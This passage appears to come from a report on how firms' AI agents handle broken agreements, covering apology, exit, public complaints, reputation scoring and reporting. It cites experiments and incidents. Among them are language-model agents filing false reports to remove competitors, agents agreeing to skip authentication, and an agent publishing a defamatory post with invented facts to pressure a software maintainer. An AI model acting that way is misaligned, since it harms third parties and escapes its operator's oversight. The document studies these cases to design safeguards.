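A free apology from GPT-5.5 or Gemini was a good sign that it would cooperate, although its partner often didn't believe the apology. Claude's apologies were informative too, since it cooperated only 41% of the time when it hadn't apologised after defecting. Mistral's apologies were a weak sign of cooperation. In games without a history, it also apologised in every game where its partner had wronged it, and all 30 of those games with free apologies ended in mutual defection.

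Paid apologies were not consistently more reliable than unpaid ones. When Gemini could pay but chose not to, it cooperated every time, but its partner defected in 18 of 22 games. When it did pay, both cooperated in all eight games. Claude showed the opposite pattern, with mutual cooperation in 3 of 14 games after a paid apology and 9 of 16 after an unpaid one. Gemini and Claude chose when to pay, so these differences don't show what effect payment had. Each game also ended after one more move, so an agent that paid had no later rounds in which to earn back the cost. In the theoretical models, an honest player pays only because it can earn the cost back in later rounds.

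Some of the failures look like confusion about what the agents were promising. The game called defection "Option A". In one game, Claude apologised, took over two penalty points, and proposed that both agents choose Option A from then on so that both would do better. Both agents did so and ended up worse off. An agent that receives an apology should therefore ask what the other side will do and when, because an agent that offers to cooperate may have the wrong action in mind.

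An agent can also restore cooperation without words, by giving up some of its own earnings. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, had Gemini Pro agents repeatedly choose quantities in a market where each unit earned less as the total rose. Acting selfishly, each would choose 5 and earn 25 a round. By the fifth round, two agents had settled at 3.75, which earned each about 28. The researchers then took control of one agent and raised its quantity to 5.625 in round 6. The other agent retaliated by raising its own to 5. In round 7 the researchers cut the first agent's quantity to 2.5, and the other agent returned to 3.75.

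The researchers call this cut an apology. By the game's formula, the betrayer gave up about 6 points by making it instead of staying at 3.75, while a betrayal of that size gains at most about 3.5 against an unsuspecting partner. The cut therefore met the condition that Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues found for a credible apology. However, this is only one scripted episode, and in the prompt they print for a companion game, Yao and colleagues told agents to match cooperation and punish exploitation. Real firms that limited quantities together might also be running a cartel, in which case the agreement should not be restored.

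### A rule for restoring trust

Giving B another chance risks little. While both firms withhold, A gets 1 a morning. If A sends its data once and B doesn't respond, A gets 0 that morning and can go back to withholding. If B does respond and keeps sending, A gets 3 a morning from that morning on. With δ at 0.9, the attempt is worthwhile if the chance that B will cooperate from now on is better than about 1 in 21. The stronger argument against forgiving quickly is that B would learn it can gain 2 from every betrayal that A overlooks. A's agent should therefore be willing to resume cooperation, but on terms that take away that gain.

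A should first ask B for an explanation it can check, including what B has changed since the breach. If B blames an expired password, it can show that the password now renews automatically. If someone at B gave the order to stop sending the data, A needs a commitment from a person with the authority to keep it.

A should then ask for repair. For an honest mistake, the missing file and a fix may be enough, since penalties don't prevent random faults. For a deliberate breach, B should cover A's loss and give up more than it gained, either in money or by providing a morning of data for free. A's agent should ask for no more than its own firm would give in B's place, and it should accept an offer only from someone with the authority to commit B's firm.

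The next deal should be smaller. The firms might exchange data for one district out of four for two weeks, which would cut A's loss from another betrayal from 3 to about 0.75. If B keeps the small deal, that is limited evidence of its intentions, because cheating would gain it only 0.5 and a patient cheat would wait for the full exchange to resume. A should therefore enlarge the deal in steps and keep some protection, such as money in escrow, when it returns to full size.

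Forgiveness encourages B to break the agreement again when B can predict it and gives up nothing to get it. A can reduce this incentive by limiting how many failures it overlooks without a penalty. If A overlooks one unexplained failure in every ten mornings, B can exploit this to average at most 3.2 while A averages 2.7. That is far less harmful than the rule that waits for two failures in a row, under which B can average 4 and A 1.5. A's agent has to keep the count in a lasting record, or B will get a new allowance every time the agent restarts without its memory.

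A's agent should also stop accepting an excuse once the promised fix has failed, and should ask for more when it knows it fails to detect many breaches. It has little to gain from forgiving in the last days of a contract, because B has few mornings left in which to reciprocate. If B refuses every form of repair but still wants A's data, B has given up nothing by apologizing, and A's agent should withhold its own file while it looks for another source.

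## Leaving the relationship

Once A's agent has found another source of traffic data, it can end the exchange with B. It doesn't need a judge for this, because it doesn't have to prove to anyone that B cheated. A's loss stops growing, because B gets no more files to take advantage of. The dispute also can't escalate much, because neither firm has anything left to withhold from the other.

If nobody else will exchange data with B, A's exit hurts and deters B as much as grim trigger would. A does better than under grim trigger because it can earn 3 a morning with its new partner. The DeepMind agents that refused all further agreements with a contract-breaker were playing Diplomacy, where a player that lost one partner had only five others left, whereas agents on an open network may have thousands of potential partners.

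### A cheat that keeps moving

Suppose B can find a new partner the same afternoon, and the new partner knows nothing about B's past. If each new partner sends its file on the first morning, B can withhold its own file, take the 5, and leave for the next firm. B then earns 5 every morning while honest firms earn 3. A's exit doesn't hurt B, because B was going to leave anyway.

*Voluntarily Separable Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara, 2009) analyses a large population of players who meet at random, play a repeated prisoner's dilemma for as long as both want to continue, and learn nothing about a new partner's past. It proves that there is no equilibrium in which everyone cooperates in the first round with a new partner, because a player that cheated and left each time would get the highest possible payoff every round. Tit-for-tat and grim trigger both start by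 cooperating, so a population that uses either of them is vulnerable to this strategy.

Their remedy is to make the start of every partnership less rewarding. Both players defect for a fixed number of opening rounds, and each stays only if the other does the same. After that they cooperate, and either one leaves as soon as the other defects. For the delivery firms, this would mean exchanging nothing for the first k mornings and getting 1 each. A cheat has to sit through those mornings with every new partner before it can take its 5, so it averages

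(k + 5)/(k + 1).

With one opening morning, a firm that cheats and then changes partners averages 3 per morning, the same as a firm that cooperates steadily. With two, the cheat's average falls to 2.33, so a patient firm does better by staying with one partner.

Honest partnerships also end sometimes, for instance when a firm closes or changes its routes, and the firm left behind has to go through another opening period. In the last two columns of the table, an honest partnership has an assumed 10% chance of ending each morning.

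| Opening mornings | Cheat's average if partnerships never end by chance | Honest firm's average with a 10% chance of ending | Cheat's average with the same chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 3.00 | 5.00 |
| 1 | 3.00 | 2.80 | 2.89 |
| 2 | 2.33 | 2.62 | 2.20 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 2.46 | 1.85 |

If p is the chance that a partnership survives to the next morning, an opening period of k mornings is long enough when p + p² + … + pᵏ is at least 1. The length of a punishment between A and B had to meet the same condition, with δ in place of p. Here the opening period with the next partner serves as the punishment. Two mornings are enough if p is at least about 0.62, and no number is enough if p is below 0.5.

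The wait also hurts honest firms, since they have to go through it whenever they change partners. Two honest newcomers would both earn more if they skipped it, but a cheat would also offer to skip it. The firms also need to agree on how long to wait. If one starts sending data a morning before the other, it gets 0 and leaves. Most designers would prefer a gentler version in which new partners exchange a little data at first and more later. This deters cheats as long as a newcomer loses more from the slow start than it could gain from one breach.

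Some players can cooperate with a new partner immediately if others defect for the first round. In one example from Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara, mutual cooperation is worth 55, cheating a cooperator 60 and mutual defection 0. If everyone defects for the first round with each new partner, players average about 50. The population is also stable when about 88% cooperate immediately and the rest defect for the first round, and both groups then average about 54. A player with a cooperative partner has a reason to stay, because the next one might defect at first.

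A little information also shortens the wait before new partners cooperate. In *Voluntarily Separable Prisoner's Dilemma with Reference Letters*, players who have reached the cooperative stage can give each other a letter to show to future partners. Nobody can verify the letter's contents, but because it exists, a shorter opening period is enough.

### Simulations and experiments with partner choice

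Computer simulations of evolving strategies suggest that the freedom to leave helps cooperators more than it helps defectors, at least under certain conditions. In *Principles of cooperation across systems*, Aktipis (2015) describes her 2004 model of a strategy called Walk Away, which always cooperates and moves elsewhere after a partner defects. It outperformed tit-for-tat, constant defection and every other strategy in the simulation. Defectors did better only when finding a new partner took little effort. That may well be the case for AI agents, which can search a directory of other agents in seconds.

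Izquierdo and colleagues removed the other features that usually support cooperation in such models and found that the option to leave could sustain a good deal of cooperation by itself if players lived long enough. But leaving doesn't necessarily eliminate defectors. *Opting out against defection leads to stable coexistence with cooperation* (2016) examines "out-for-tat", a strategy that cooperates but leaves when its partner defects, and finds that cooperators and defectors both persist.

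*Repeated games with partner choice* (Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues, 2025) compares the same evolutionary simulation with and without the option to leave a partner. The 100 players used small programs that could mutate into almost any strategy, and they knew nothing about a new partner's past. Average cooperation was 42% higher when players could leave, though that figure depends on the range of payoffs tested.

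Leaving a partner that defects can help cooperation because cooperators stay together, so cheats looking for a new partner mostly find other cheats. Populations in which everyone defected also moved towards cooperation sooner when players could leave. Players that left after a defection did better than players that stayed and defected in return, wherever cooperation survived in the long run. But when cheats were rare, a cheat earned more among players that left, because it was free to exploit someone else instead of being kept with a partner it could no longer exploit. If firm A quietly drops firm B for breaking an agreement, A is protected, but B can still cheat the next firm it approaches.

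People also cooperate more when they can choose their partners often enough. Rand, Arbesman and Christakis (2011), in *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans*, had people play a cooperation game on a network. *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks* (Jordan, Rand and colleagues, 2013), which reused the data, describes the set-up. Groups averaged 20 people. In each round, a player could give up 50 points per neighbour to give every neighbour 100, or give up nothing. After each round there was an 80% chance of another.

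In one version of the experiment, players kept the same neighbours throughout. In two others, the computer picked a share of all pairs after each round, 10% in one version and 30% in the other, and let one member of each pair make or break the link between them. Cooperation declined over time in the fixed networks and in those where 10% of pairs could change. It remained stable when 30% could change, because players tended to cut links with defectors and form new ones with cooperators.

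However, before deciding, the player learned what the other person had done in the previous round, so a defector, unlike B, couldn't approach people who knew nothing about it. The experiment is better evidence for leaving combined with information about a partner's last move than for leaving by itself.

Being able to move away from cheats had no noticeable effect on cooperation in an experiment reported in *Short-Range Mobility and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Antonioni, Tomassini and Sánchez, 2015). People played a prisoner's dilemma on a partly empty grid and could move short distances. Groups of cooperators formed but broke up within a few rounds, as those at the edges stopped putting up with being cheated.

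### Leaving now or trying once more

The players in the simulation by Graser and colleagues never made errors. Real firms do, so an agent that leaves after every missing file will abandon many honest partners. Suppose one working morning in ten goes wrong, giving one firm 0 and the other 5. Two firms that overlook such errors average 2.95 a morning. If they separate after every error and each goes through two opening mornings with a new partner, they average about 2.6. If each also needs five mornings to find that partner, earning 1 on each, the average falls to about 2.1.

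A can compare its chances with B to its chances with a new partner. Suppose 95% of other firms are honest, a new partnership starts with two mornings without data, and δ is 0.9. A could leave today, or send B one more file and leave tomorrow if B withholds again. Trying once more is worthwhile if B has more than about a 39% chance of keeping its word from now on. If A would need five mornings to find a new partner, about 15% is enough. After a deliberate breach, B should still have to repair the damage before A tries again.

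### Notice, time to cure and termination

Contract law has long dealt with how to leave a partner that may just be late. The United Nations Convention on Contracts for the International Sale of Goods (CISG) is a useful model because it sets out the steps in order.

Suppose A orders forty van sensors from a manufacturer in another country, for delivery on 1 June, and nothing arrives. Under Article 47 of the convention, A may give the seller a reasonable extra period to deliver, say until 16 June. During that period, A may not use any remedy for the breach unless the seller gives notice that it won't deliver by then. A can still claim damages for the delay afterwards. Unless the contract says otherwise, A doesn't have to pay until the seller makes the sensors available, so A gives up little by waiting.

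If 16 June passes without a delivery, A may end the contract, which the convention calls declaring it avoided. A doesn't have to show that the delay was serious. In a commentary on these notices, Liu describes them as a way to end a contract over a breach that isn't fundamental, though only in a limited area. The notice has to demand performance and set a period for it. The rule doesn't cover sensors that arrive on time but work badly. A could end the contract over those only if the breach were fundamental, meaning that it deprived A of most of what it was entitled to expect, and the seller can often repair or replace the sensors first. *Article 64* similarly lets a seller end the contract if the buyer doesn't pay or take delivery within the extra time.

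After a fundamental breach, A can end the contract without allowing extra time. For example, if the contract said that A needed the sensors for a one-day event on 2 June, A would have no use for them on the 16th. A must always notify the seller that it is ending the contract. If the seller delivers late and A wants to refuse the goods, A must say so within a reasonable time or lose the right to refuse them.

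The convention also allows a party to suspend its own performance before the other side's is due if it becomes apparent that the other side won't perform a substantial part of its obligations, for example because it is running out of money. The suspending party must give notice immediately and resume if the other side provides adequate assurance.

When goods arrive in instalments, a buyer can cancel one delivery if there is a serious failure in it, but can cancel the later ones only with good grounds for expecting further serious failures. This rule suits the daily traffic file, because A can be much surer that B is cheating after a second, independent failure than after the first.

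The convention applies to sales of goods between businesses in different countries, if both countries have joined it or if the law of a country that has joined governs the contract. The parties can exclude it. It doesn't cover ordinary consumer purchases or contracts mainly for services, and lawyers disagree about how far it covers software. A and B are in the same city and exchange data, so it doesn't apply to them. But they can write the same steps into their agreement, with periods that suit a daily file. A reasonable period might be two days for traffic data, compared with two weeks for sensors.

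### How A's agent should leave

A's agent should first pause sending its own file, which limits the loss and is easy to reverse. It should then send a notice that states which files are missing, when B must resume, and that the agreement will end if it doesn't. The notice should also go to a person at B's firm, because B's agent may be the part that has failed. A's agent should not add new penalties before that deadline. If B resumes in time, the exchange continues.

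If the deadline passes, the agent sends a final notice and closes the connections between the two firms. It cancels any passwords and access keys it gave B's agent and stops using the ones it received. It retrieves A's data from shared folders, leaves B's data there untouched, and deletes A's copies of B's data if the agreement requires it. If B might misuse its access, the agent should cancel that access immediately, without waiting for the notice period to end.

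Some work will be unfinished. A's agent may have planned next week's routes using B's speeds, or promised a customer a delivery time that depends on them. The agent should give A a list of these commitments, with their deadlines and any substitute source it has found, so that B's breach doesn't cause A to break promises to others.

A should keep the agreement, the delivery logs and both notices. Unlike Walk Away, a firm's agent needs a memory of past partners. If A restarts without a record, it may sign up with B again a week later. If A runs several copies, each one has to know that the agreement has ended. The record won't help A recognise B under a new name.

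### When leaving is wrong or impossible

Aktipis points out that people often can't walk away, because they have no good alternative, have made commitments or fear punishment for leaving. An agent can be in the same position. If B is the only source of traffic data in the city and sends it every other morning, A still does better by continuing to send every day than by leaving. B may know this and offer less. A's agent can still withhold its own data for a while, but a threat to leave for good would be hard to believe. A could have protected itself by using a second supplier for a small share of its data from the start.

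Agents that share a system may stay in contact even after one ends the relationship. The coding agents in Anthropic's turf-war experiment all worked on the same server, and any agent that withdrew left the server to the others and didn't finish its user's program. An agent in that position should stop relying on the agent that broke the agreement and ask whoever runs the system to separate their work.

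The principal may also need the result more than it needs a reliable partner. If A's vans carry medicines, half of B's files may be better than none until A finds a replacement. The agent can keep the exchange going while objecting to the missing files in writing, so that B can't later treat the continued exchange as consent.

A designer can let an agent pause an exchange without asking, but a person should approve ending a contract. If the agent ends a contract because it misread the terms, or over a breach that wasn't serious enough to justify leaving, its own firm breaks the agreement and may owe the other firm damages.

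## Complaining in public

If A's agent leaves quietly, B can still cheat the next firm. A public complaint warns that firm, and it can also make B lose more than A could take from it alone. If a breach gains B 20, A can't deter it alone, even by withholding its data forever. But if B also exchanges data with nine other firms, and they read A's complaint and join A in withholding data from B for two mornings, B loses about 34 at a discount factor of 0.9.

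This works only if B cheats one firm at a time. If B cheated all ten on the same morning, it would gain ten times as much, and the complaint would come too late. Wolitzky (2022) explains in *Cooperation in Large Societies*, a survey of the theory, that having more partners does not by itself make cooperation easier to sustain when a player can cheat them all at once. Complaints deter cheating best when the chances to cheat come one after another, with enough time between them for news to spread.

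### Cooperation with and without shared information

Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, showed that communities whose members keep changing partners can sustain cooperation even if each member knows only what has happened to it. Each member cooperates until someone defects against it, and from then on defects against everyone. If B cheats A on Monday, A withholds data from C on Tuesday, and C withholds from someone else on Wednesday. The number of defectors roughly doubles each day at first, and eventually B can find nobody who cooperates, so a patient firm would rather not defect in the first place.

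Most of the punishment falls on firms that did nothing wrong, and a single crashed server could trigger it. Later versions restart cooperation from time to time, so they can survive rare errors. But Wolitzky reports that they fail in large populations if each player has even a small chance of being one that always defects. Average payoffs then fall almost to the level of mutual defection.

In Kandori's other main result, each player has a label, such as a reputation, a membership or a licence, which the community updates by a fixed rule. Patient players can then sustain any outcome that benefits them all. The labels let firms withhold data from B alone. Gossip can have the same effect if players tell each new partner what they know about the others.

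*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested gossip on eight language models. In the main game, an agent could give up something to help another, and no two agents met twice, so nobody could repay or retaliate directly. Without gossip, the four reasoning models never helped. When the potential recipient could post publicly about how the other agent had behaved, the same models helped in 69% to 100% of rounds.

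The researchers also added two agents that always defected, praised each other and falsely criticised the rest. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more than these two, because they compared the messages with their own experience. But cooperation dropped sharply when the researchers replaced the written messages with an unexplained 1 or 0, so a complaint that gives reasons is more useful than a bare score.

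### How to score a firm that punishes a cheat

Under image scoring, the simplest scoring rule, an agent's score is the number of times it has cooperated minus the number of times it has defected, regardless of whom it was dealing with. If C refuses to send data to B because B cheated A, C's score falls as much as if C had cheated an honest firm.

The traffic payoffs show why this is a problem. Suppose firms can see only how often each of the others has sent or withheld data, and let V be the future business that C gains by sending today. If C's partner is honest, C gets 3 by sending and 5 by withholding, so C sends only if V is at least 2. If C's partner is a cheat that will withhold, C gets 0 by sending and 1 by withholding, so C withholds only if V is at most 1. No value of V makes C both send to honest partners and withhold from cheats. Wolitzky gives the general theorem that, with payoffs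 and records of this kind, the only strict equilibrium (one in which any player would lose by deviating) is for everyone to defect.

In the 2000s, Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched for rules that avoid this. They studied rules that label each player good or bad and can take both players' labels into account. Eight of these rules, now known as the leading eight, keep cooperation stable. Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025), in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, set out what the eight have in common. A good player stays good when it helps another good player and becomes bad when it refuses one. It may refuse a bad player and stay good. A bad player becomes good again by helping a good one.

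The table shows one case under image scoring, simplified to two labels, and under Simple Standing, one of the leading eight. Each day, one firm asks another for data. All the firms start out good, and good firms refuse bad ones.

| Day | Request | Image scoring | Simple Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | A asks B | B refuses and becomes bad | B refuses and becomes bad |
| Tuesday | B asks C | C refuses and becomes bad | C refuses and stays good |
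| Wednesday | C asks D | D refuses and becomes bad | D sends and stays good |
| Thursday | D asks E | E refuses and becomes bad | E sends and stays good |
| Friday | A asks B | B sends and becomes good | B sends and becomes good |

Under image scoring, B ends the week with a good reputation, while C, D and E have bad ones even though they cheated nobody. Under Simple Standing, all five have good reputations.

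The leading eight rules differ on how to judge C if it sends B its data anyway. Under Simple Standing, C keeps its good reputation, but under a stricter rule called Stern Judging, C gets a bad one for helping a cheat. Simple Standing suits commercial agents better, because C may have a contract with B that it has to keep.

All eight rules need more information than image scoring, and Glynatsi and colleagues assume that everyone agrees on who is good. If D never heard that B cheated A, C's refusal looks to D like a breach. C should therefore give its reason when it refuses.

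C can also avoid the problem by declining to make a deal with B. A firm that expects its partner to cooperate doesn't want to decline, so a refusal in advance is unlikely to hide a betrayal. Wolitzky reports that cooperation becomes much more robust when players have this option, even if records show only a player's own actions. A reputation system should therefore record declined deals separately from broken ones.

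### Why most complaints may be false

Suppose agents break 2% of their deals, 80% of the victims complain, and 5% of the deals that agents keep also lead to a complaint, through error or malice. Out of 1,000 deals, agents break 20 and keep 980. The broken deals lead to 16 true complaints and the kept deals to 49 false ones, so about 25% of the 65 complaints are true.

Encouraging victims to speak up hardly helps, since the share of complaints that are true would rise only to 29% even if all 20 complained. Cutting false complaints to 1% of kept deals would instead raise it to 62%. Checking complaints also helps. If a checker accepts 90% of true complaints and 10% of false ones, about 75% of the complaints it accepts are true.

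The number of complaints against an agent can also mislead. At these rates, an honest agent with 400 deals will have drawn about 20 complaints, while a cheat that broke 10 of its 20 deals will have drawn eight or nine. Other agents should look at the share of deals that led to a complaint and give more weight to complaints that come with evidence.

### When competitors can report each other

The 5% rate assumes that false complaints occur at random, but a competitor may have a lot to gain from making one. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) built three simulated markets in which language models could report each other for breaking the rules. A reported model could be removed, after which it earned nothing.

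- In the social media market, 16 to 64 agents wrote posts to promote products, and 64 simulated users voted for the posts they liked. The rules, adapted from Meta's advertising standards, banned deceptive claims, among other things.
- In the chatbot market, agents competed in pairs to answer the same request, and five simulated users picked the winner. The rules came from OpenAI's policies.
- In the fishing market, 4 to 20 agents shared a lake that started with 3,000 fish, and overfishing could wipe out the stock. The rules came from a United Nations code for responsible fishing.

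Each simulation lasted 15 rounds, and half of the agents were bad. The researchers made some of the bad agents by further training a model on bad advice and insecure code, unrelated to the markets or to reporting. They made others by giving them instructions that ranged from winning by any means to deliberately misusing reports. A separate language model judged which agents had really broken the rules.

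The first enforcement mechanism removed every agent that anyone reported. In the social media and chatbot markets, the specially trained bad agents filed many false reports, and good agents were removed almost as fast as bad ones. Some of the bad agents wrote in their reasoning that they were using reports to eliminate competitors. In the fishing market, these agents reported mostly real offenders, probably because removing an agent that overfished left more fish for the rest. But when the researchers merely told the bad agents to win at all costs, false reports removed most of the agents from the fishery within three rounds.

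Ye and Steinhardt then tried four other mechanisms:

- Checked has a small language model examine each report, and removes the target only if the model finds a clear violation.
- Backfire does the same, but removes the reporter if the model rejects the report.
- RepVote gives each reporter a reliability score. The scores of everyone who reports the same agent add up, and the model checks the case only when the total is high enough.
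- EscRepVote works like RepVote, but takes off more for each further false report.

In RepVote, a reporter with v confirmed reports and f rejected ones has a score of

(2 + v)/(3 + v + f).

A new agent starts with a score of 2/3, just enough to trigger a check. One false report lowers the score to 0.5 and a second to 0.4. An agent can still keep a usable score by mixing true and false reports. EscRepVote prevents this by replacing f with k(1 + 2 + … + f), where k sets how harsh the penalty is. If k is 3, the first false report lowers the score to 0.33 and the second to 0.17.

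The table shows how well each mechanism removed bad agents while sparing good ones. Removing agents at random would score 1. The first three columns cover the specially trained bad agents, and the last column gives the lowest score across all 12 combinations of market and bad agent.

| Mechanism | Social media | Chatbot | Fishing | Lowest of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove everyone reported | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.74 |
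| Checked | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 0.92 |
| Backfire | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 0.72 |
| RepVote | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.25 |
| EscRepVote | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.77 |

Backfire did very well against agents ordered to misuse reports, scoring 6.83 in one chatbot setting. But it removes good agents for a single honest mistake, and in another chatbot setting it did worse than chance. EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 settings, and in eight it also needed less checking than Checked. A platform that can't predict what its bad agents will be like should probably penalise a first false complaint mildly and later ones much more harshly.

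These markets were simplified. Real agents don't divide neatly into good and bad, few markets have as many bad agents as these did, and the experiments did not cover attacks on the checking model itself.

### Retaliation against the complainer

Honest victims may keep quiet because they expect the other side to retaliate. eBay's buyers and sellers used to rate each other after a sale. *Engineering Trust* (Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels, 2013) studied sales from 2006 and 2007 and found that the two ratings tended to match. Sellers often gave theirs soon after the buyer did, especially when both were negative. A buyer who expected a negative rating in return had a reason not to report a bad sale.

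In 2008 eBay stopped letting sellers give buyers negative ratings. This protects buyers who complain, but sellers can no longer warn each other about a bad buyer. The rule would suit A and B poorly, since both send and receive data. A platform could instead hide ratings until both sides have submitted one or a deadline has passed, so neither can base its rating on the other's.

The length of the punishment also affects whether agents report honestly. Wolitzky describes work by Ali and Miller showing that a community can get its members to report truthfully on each other's standing if it shuns offenders for a while, but not if it shuns them forever.

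### New names and fake reviewers

A complaint is attached to a name, and B's agent may be able to change its name. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick point out in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001) that an agent that can do this can never be worse off than a newcomer.

The remedy they analyse is to make newcomers accept poor terms at first, such as sending their data before receiving any. This resembles the slow start that deters cheats who keep changing partners. It also burdens honest newcomers, so the community would do better to identify its members reliably.

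Most identity systems for AI agents in 2026 offer little protection. One of the best known is ERC-8004, a standard for public registries of agents on blockchains, which are shared databases that no single operator controls. Anyone can register an agent there or rate someone else's. The standard went live in January, and by October blockchain-based markets had more than 550,000 registered agents, as Zhang, Luo and Kate report in *AgentValve* (2026).

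*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined the ERC-8004 registries on three blockchains up to mid-May. On the three chains, only 3%, 4% and 15% of registered agents had both a valid description and an address where others could reach them. More than 98% of ratings had neither proof of payment nor a link to a task, so a reader couldn't tell whether the reviewer had ever dealt with the agent. Between 59% and 91% of reviewers showed signs of belonging to coordinated groups of fake accounts.

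A single top rating was enough to raise the typical rated agent's score above 90, and submitting one typically cost less than six cents. Ruining a reputation is just as cheap. An owner can also sell a registered identity, so an agent's record may describe someone else's behavior.

*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) argues that an identity should tie together an agent's operator, model or software version, permissions and past conduct. A's complaint could then name both B's agent and the firm behind it, and the firm would find it harder to start afresh. Someone also has to check the identity. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) describes a test in which language-model agents sometimes agreed to skip authentication. The designer should have ordinary software do this check so that the model can't waive it.

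Other designs allow fake identities but limit the damage they can do. In AgentValve, each agent sets a limit on how much it trusts each of the others, and a payment can go through only along a chain of agents with enough unused trust. If honest agents extend a total trust of 20 to a group of cheats, they can lose at most 20, however many fake members the group creates. The limit held in tests with 10,000 fake identities. A complaint permanently uses up some of this trust, so false complaints could do harm, but an attacker can file them only after earning trust by paying honest agents.

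*DART* (Kumal, Liu and Xu, 2026) bases each agent's reputation on how well its work passes checks, instead of on complaints. A central program assigns tasks, and other agents check the results. This suits work that software can test, such as writing code. A and B have no central program, but a shared service could at least record whether each morning's file arrived on time.

### The attack on a software maintainer

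In February 2026, an AI agent publicly attacked a person who had broken no agreement with it. Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain Matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. He rejected a small code change from the agent's account, MJ Rathbun, because the project required contributions to come from people, according to a news report listed in the AI Incident Database. The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written, which accused Shambaugh of prejudice (Willison, 2026).

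Shambaugh gives his own account in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The agent's post was about 1,100 words long and contained invented facts, and he believes it was meant to shame him into accepting the agent's code. The agent's anonymous operator later came forward and said they had not ordered the post or read it before it appeared. When the agent told them about comments on its work, they usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The agent's standing instructions included "Don't stand down" and a direction not to let humans or AI bully it.

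Nobody can verify the operator's story. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted on its own, a 20% chance that the operator directed it, and a 5% chance that a person wrote the post while posing as an AI. The agent later apologized publicly but left the attack online, and the operator kept the agent running for six days after the attack. According to The Shamblog, an Ars Technica article about the incident also contained quotes that an AI tool had made up.

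Shambaugh had promised the agent nothing, and a project is free to turn down code. Had the agent checked this first, it would have had no complaint to publish. It could have asked the maintainers to reconsider their rule. But its instructions were to push back when it was right, and they included no way to check whether anyone had wronged it. An agent with similar instructions could just as easily treat a competitor's lower price, or a partner's decision not to renew a contract, as a betrayal.

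### What a fair complaint contains

A's complaint should state facts that others can check. It might say that on 2 March B agreed to send its speed data by six every morning, that no file arrived on 10 or 11 March, and that B did not answer A's questions on either day. A can attach its delivery logs and the messages in which B agreed to the terms, after removing anything confidential. A should quote the terms exactly, because readers may understand "every morning" differently. A should not say that B is dishonest, because it can only infer why the files are missing.

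A should show B the complaint before anyone else sees it and give B time to answer, perhaps two working days for a daily file. If B explains that its server failed and A can confirm this, A may have nothing left to publish. If they still disagree, B's answer should appear beside the complaint. A should not offer to keep quiet in return for better terms, because that would turn the complaint into a threat and in many countries could amount to blackmail.

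A also has to keep the complaint accurate after publishing it. If B pays compensation and starts sending data again, A should add that to the complaint. If A finds the missing files in its own spam filter, it should withdraw the complaint and tell everyone who received it. ERC-8004 supports some of this, since anyone can reply to a rating and a reviewer can revoke one, though the revoked rating stays visible, marked as revoked. An expiry date would help too, because A's agent may lose its records or shut down before it can correct the complaint.

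Finally, A's agent needs its principal's consent. A false accusation can make the firm liable for defamation, and even a true one can reveal its business arrangements or upset other partners. The agent can gather the evidence and write a draft, but a person at the firm should read both before anything goes out.

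## Reporting to the principal, the platform or the law

A public complaint works only if the firms that read it choose to act. A report goes to someone who can fix the problem directly, for instance by repairing B's server, returning money from escrow or ordering B to pay. A mistaken report can therefore do more damage than a mistaken complaint, and A's agent should need more permission the further outside its own firm it reports.

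### Where a report can go

| Recipient | What it can do | What evidence it needs | May the agent go there without permission? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, the agent's own principal | Change the agent's instructions, call B, approve a penalty, drop the matter | The agent's logs, and a note of what it doesn't know | Yes, always |
| B, the other agent's operator | Fix a fault, correct or pause B's agent | Dates, messages and the term that B's agent missed | Yes, to report a fault, but an accusation needs approval |
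| The platform or payment network | Hold or return money, suspend an agent, identify its operator | The agreed terms and the transaction records | Only for routine claims that A has approved in advance |
| An arbitrator | Decide what one firm owes the other | Both sides' records and arguments | No |
| A regulator, the police or a court | Demand documents, impose fines, prosecute, award damages | Facts that suggest a breach of the law, and people who can answer questions about them | No |

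The report to A should be short enough for a busy person to act on. It should say what B promised, what is missing, what the agent has checked and done, and which decision it needs by when. Reports also shouldn't come too often. If A exchanges daily files with ten firms and each misses one file in ten, an agent that reported every missing file would send about one report a day, and its manager would soon stop reading them. The agent can put single failures in a weekly summary and save immediate reports for repeated or expensive ones.

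If nobody at A replies, the agent should try a second contact and keep its own file on hold. It shouldn't treat the lack of a reply as permission to go to the police. In the Vending-Bench Arena games, reports to management got only an automatic reply, so a designer should make sure a named person reads the reports.

B's staff may not know that their agent has failed, and they can often fix the problem faster than anyone else. If B refuses to cooperate, a platform can do more, but it may accept claims only for a limited time. A can approve routine claims in advance, such as a refund request for any file that is two days late, so that its agent doesn't miss the deadline while waiting for an answer.

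An arbitrator is a private judge, and usually has power over B only if both firms agreed to arbitration. Most countries have joined the 1958 New York Convention, under which their courts enforce arbitrators' decisions made in other member countries. Firms that choose arbitration usually give up the right to take the same dispute to court, so a person should make that choice.

To win a contract claim, A usually doesn't have to prove that B meant to break the agreement. B may owe damages for a missing traffic file even if B's server crashed. Criminal fraud does require proof of intent, and a missing traffic file is normally not a matter for the police.

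The agent should sometimes depart from the order in the table. If B's agent has broken into A's server, A's agent should alert its own firm and the platform's security staff at once, because B's operator may be behind the attack. If the broken agreement was a cartel, A's lawyers need to know before anyone contacts B. A can also authorise a few emergency reports in advance, such as a call for an ambulance when one of its vans crashes.

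### The law merchant

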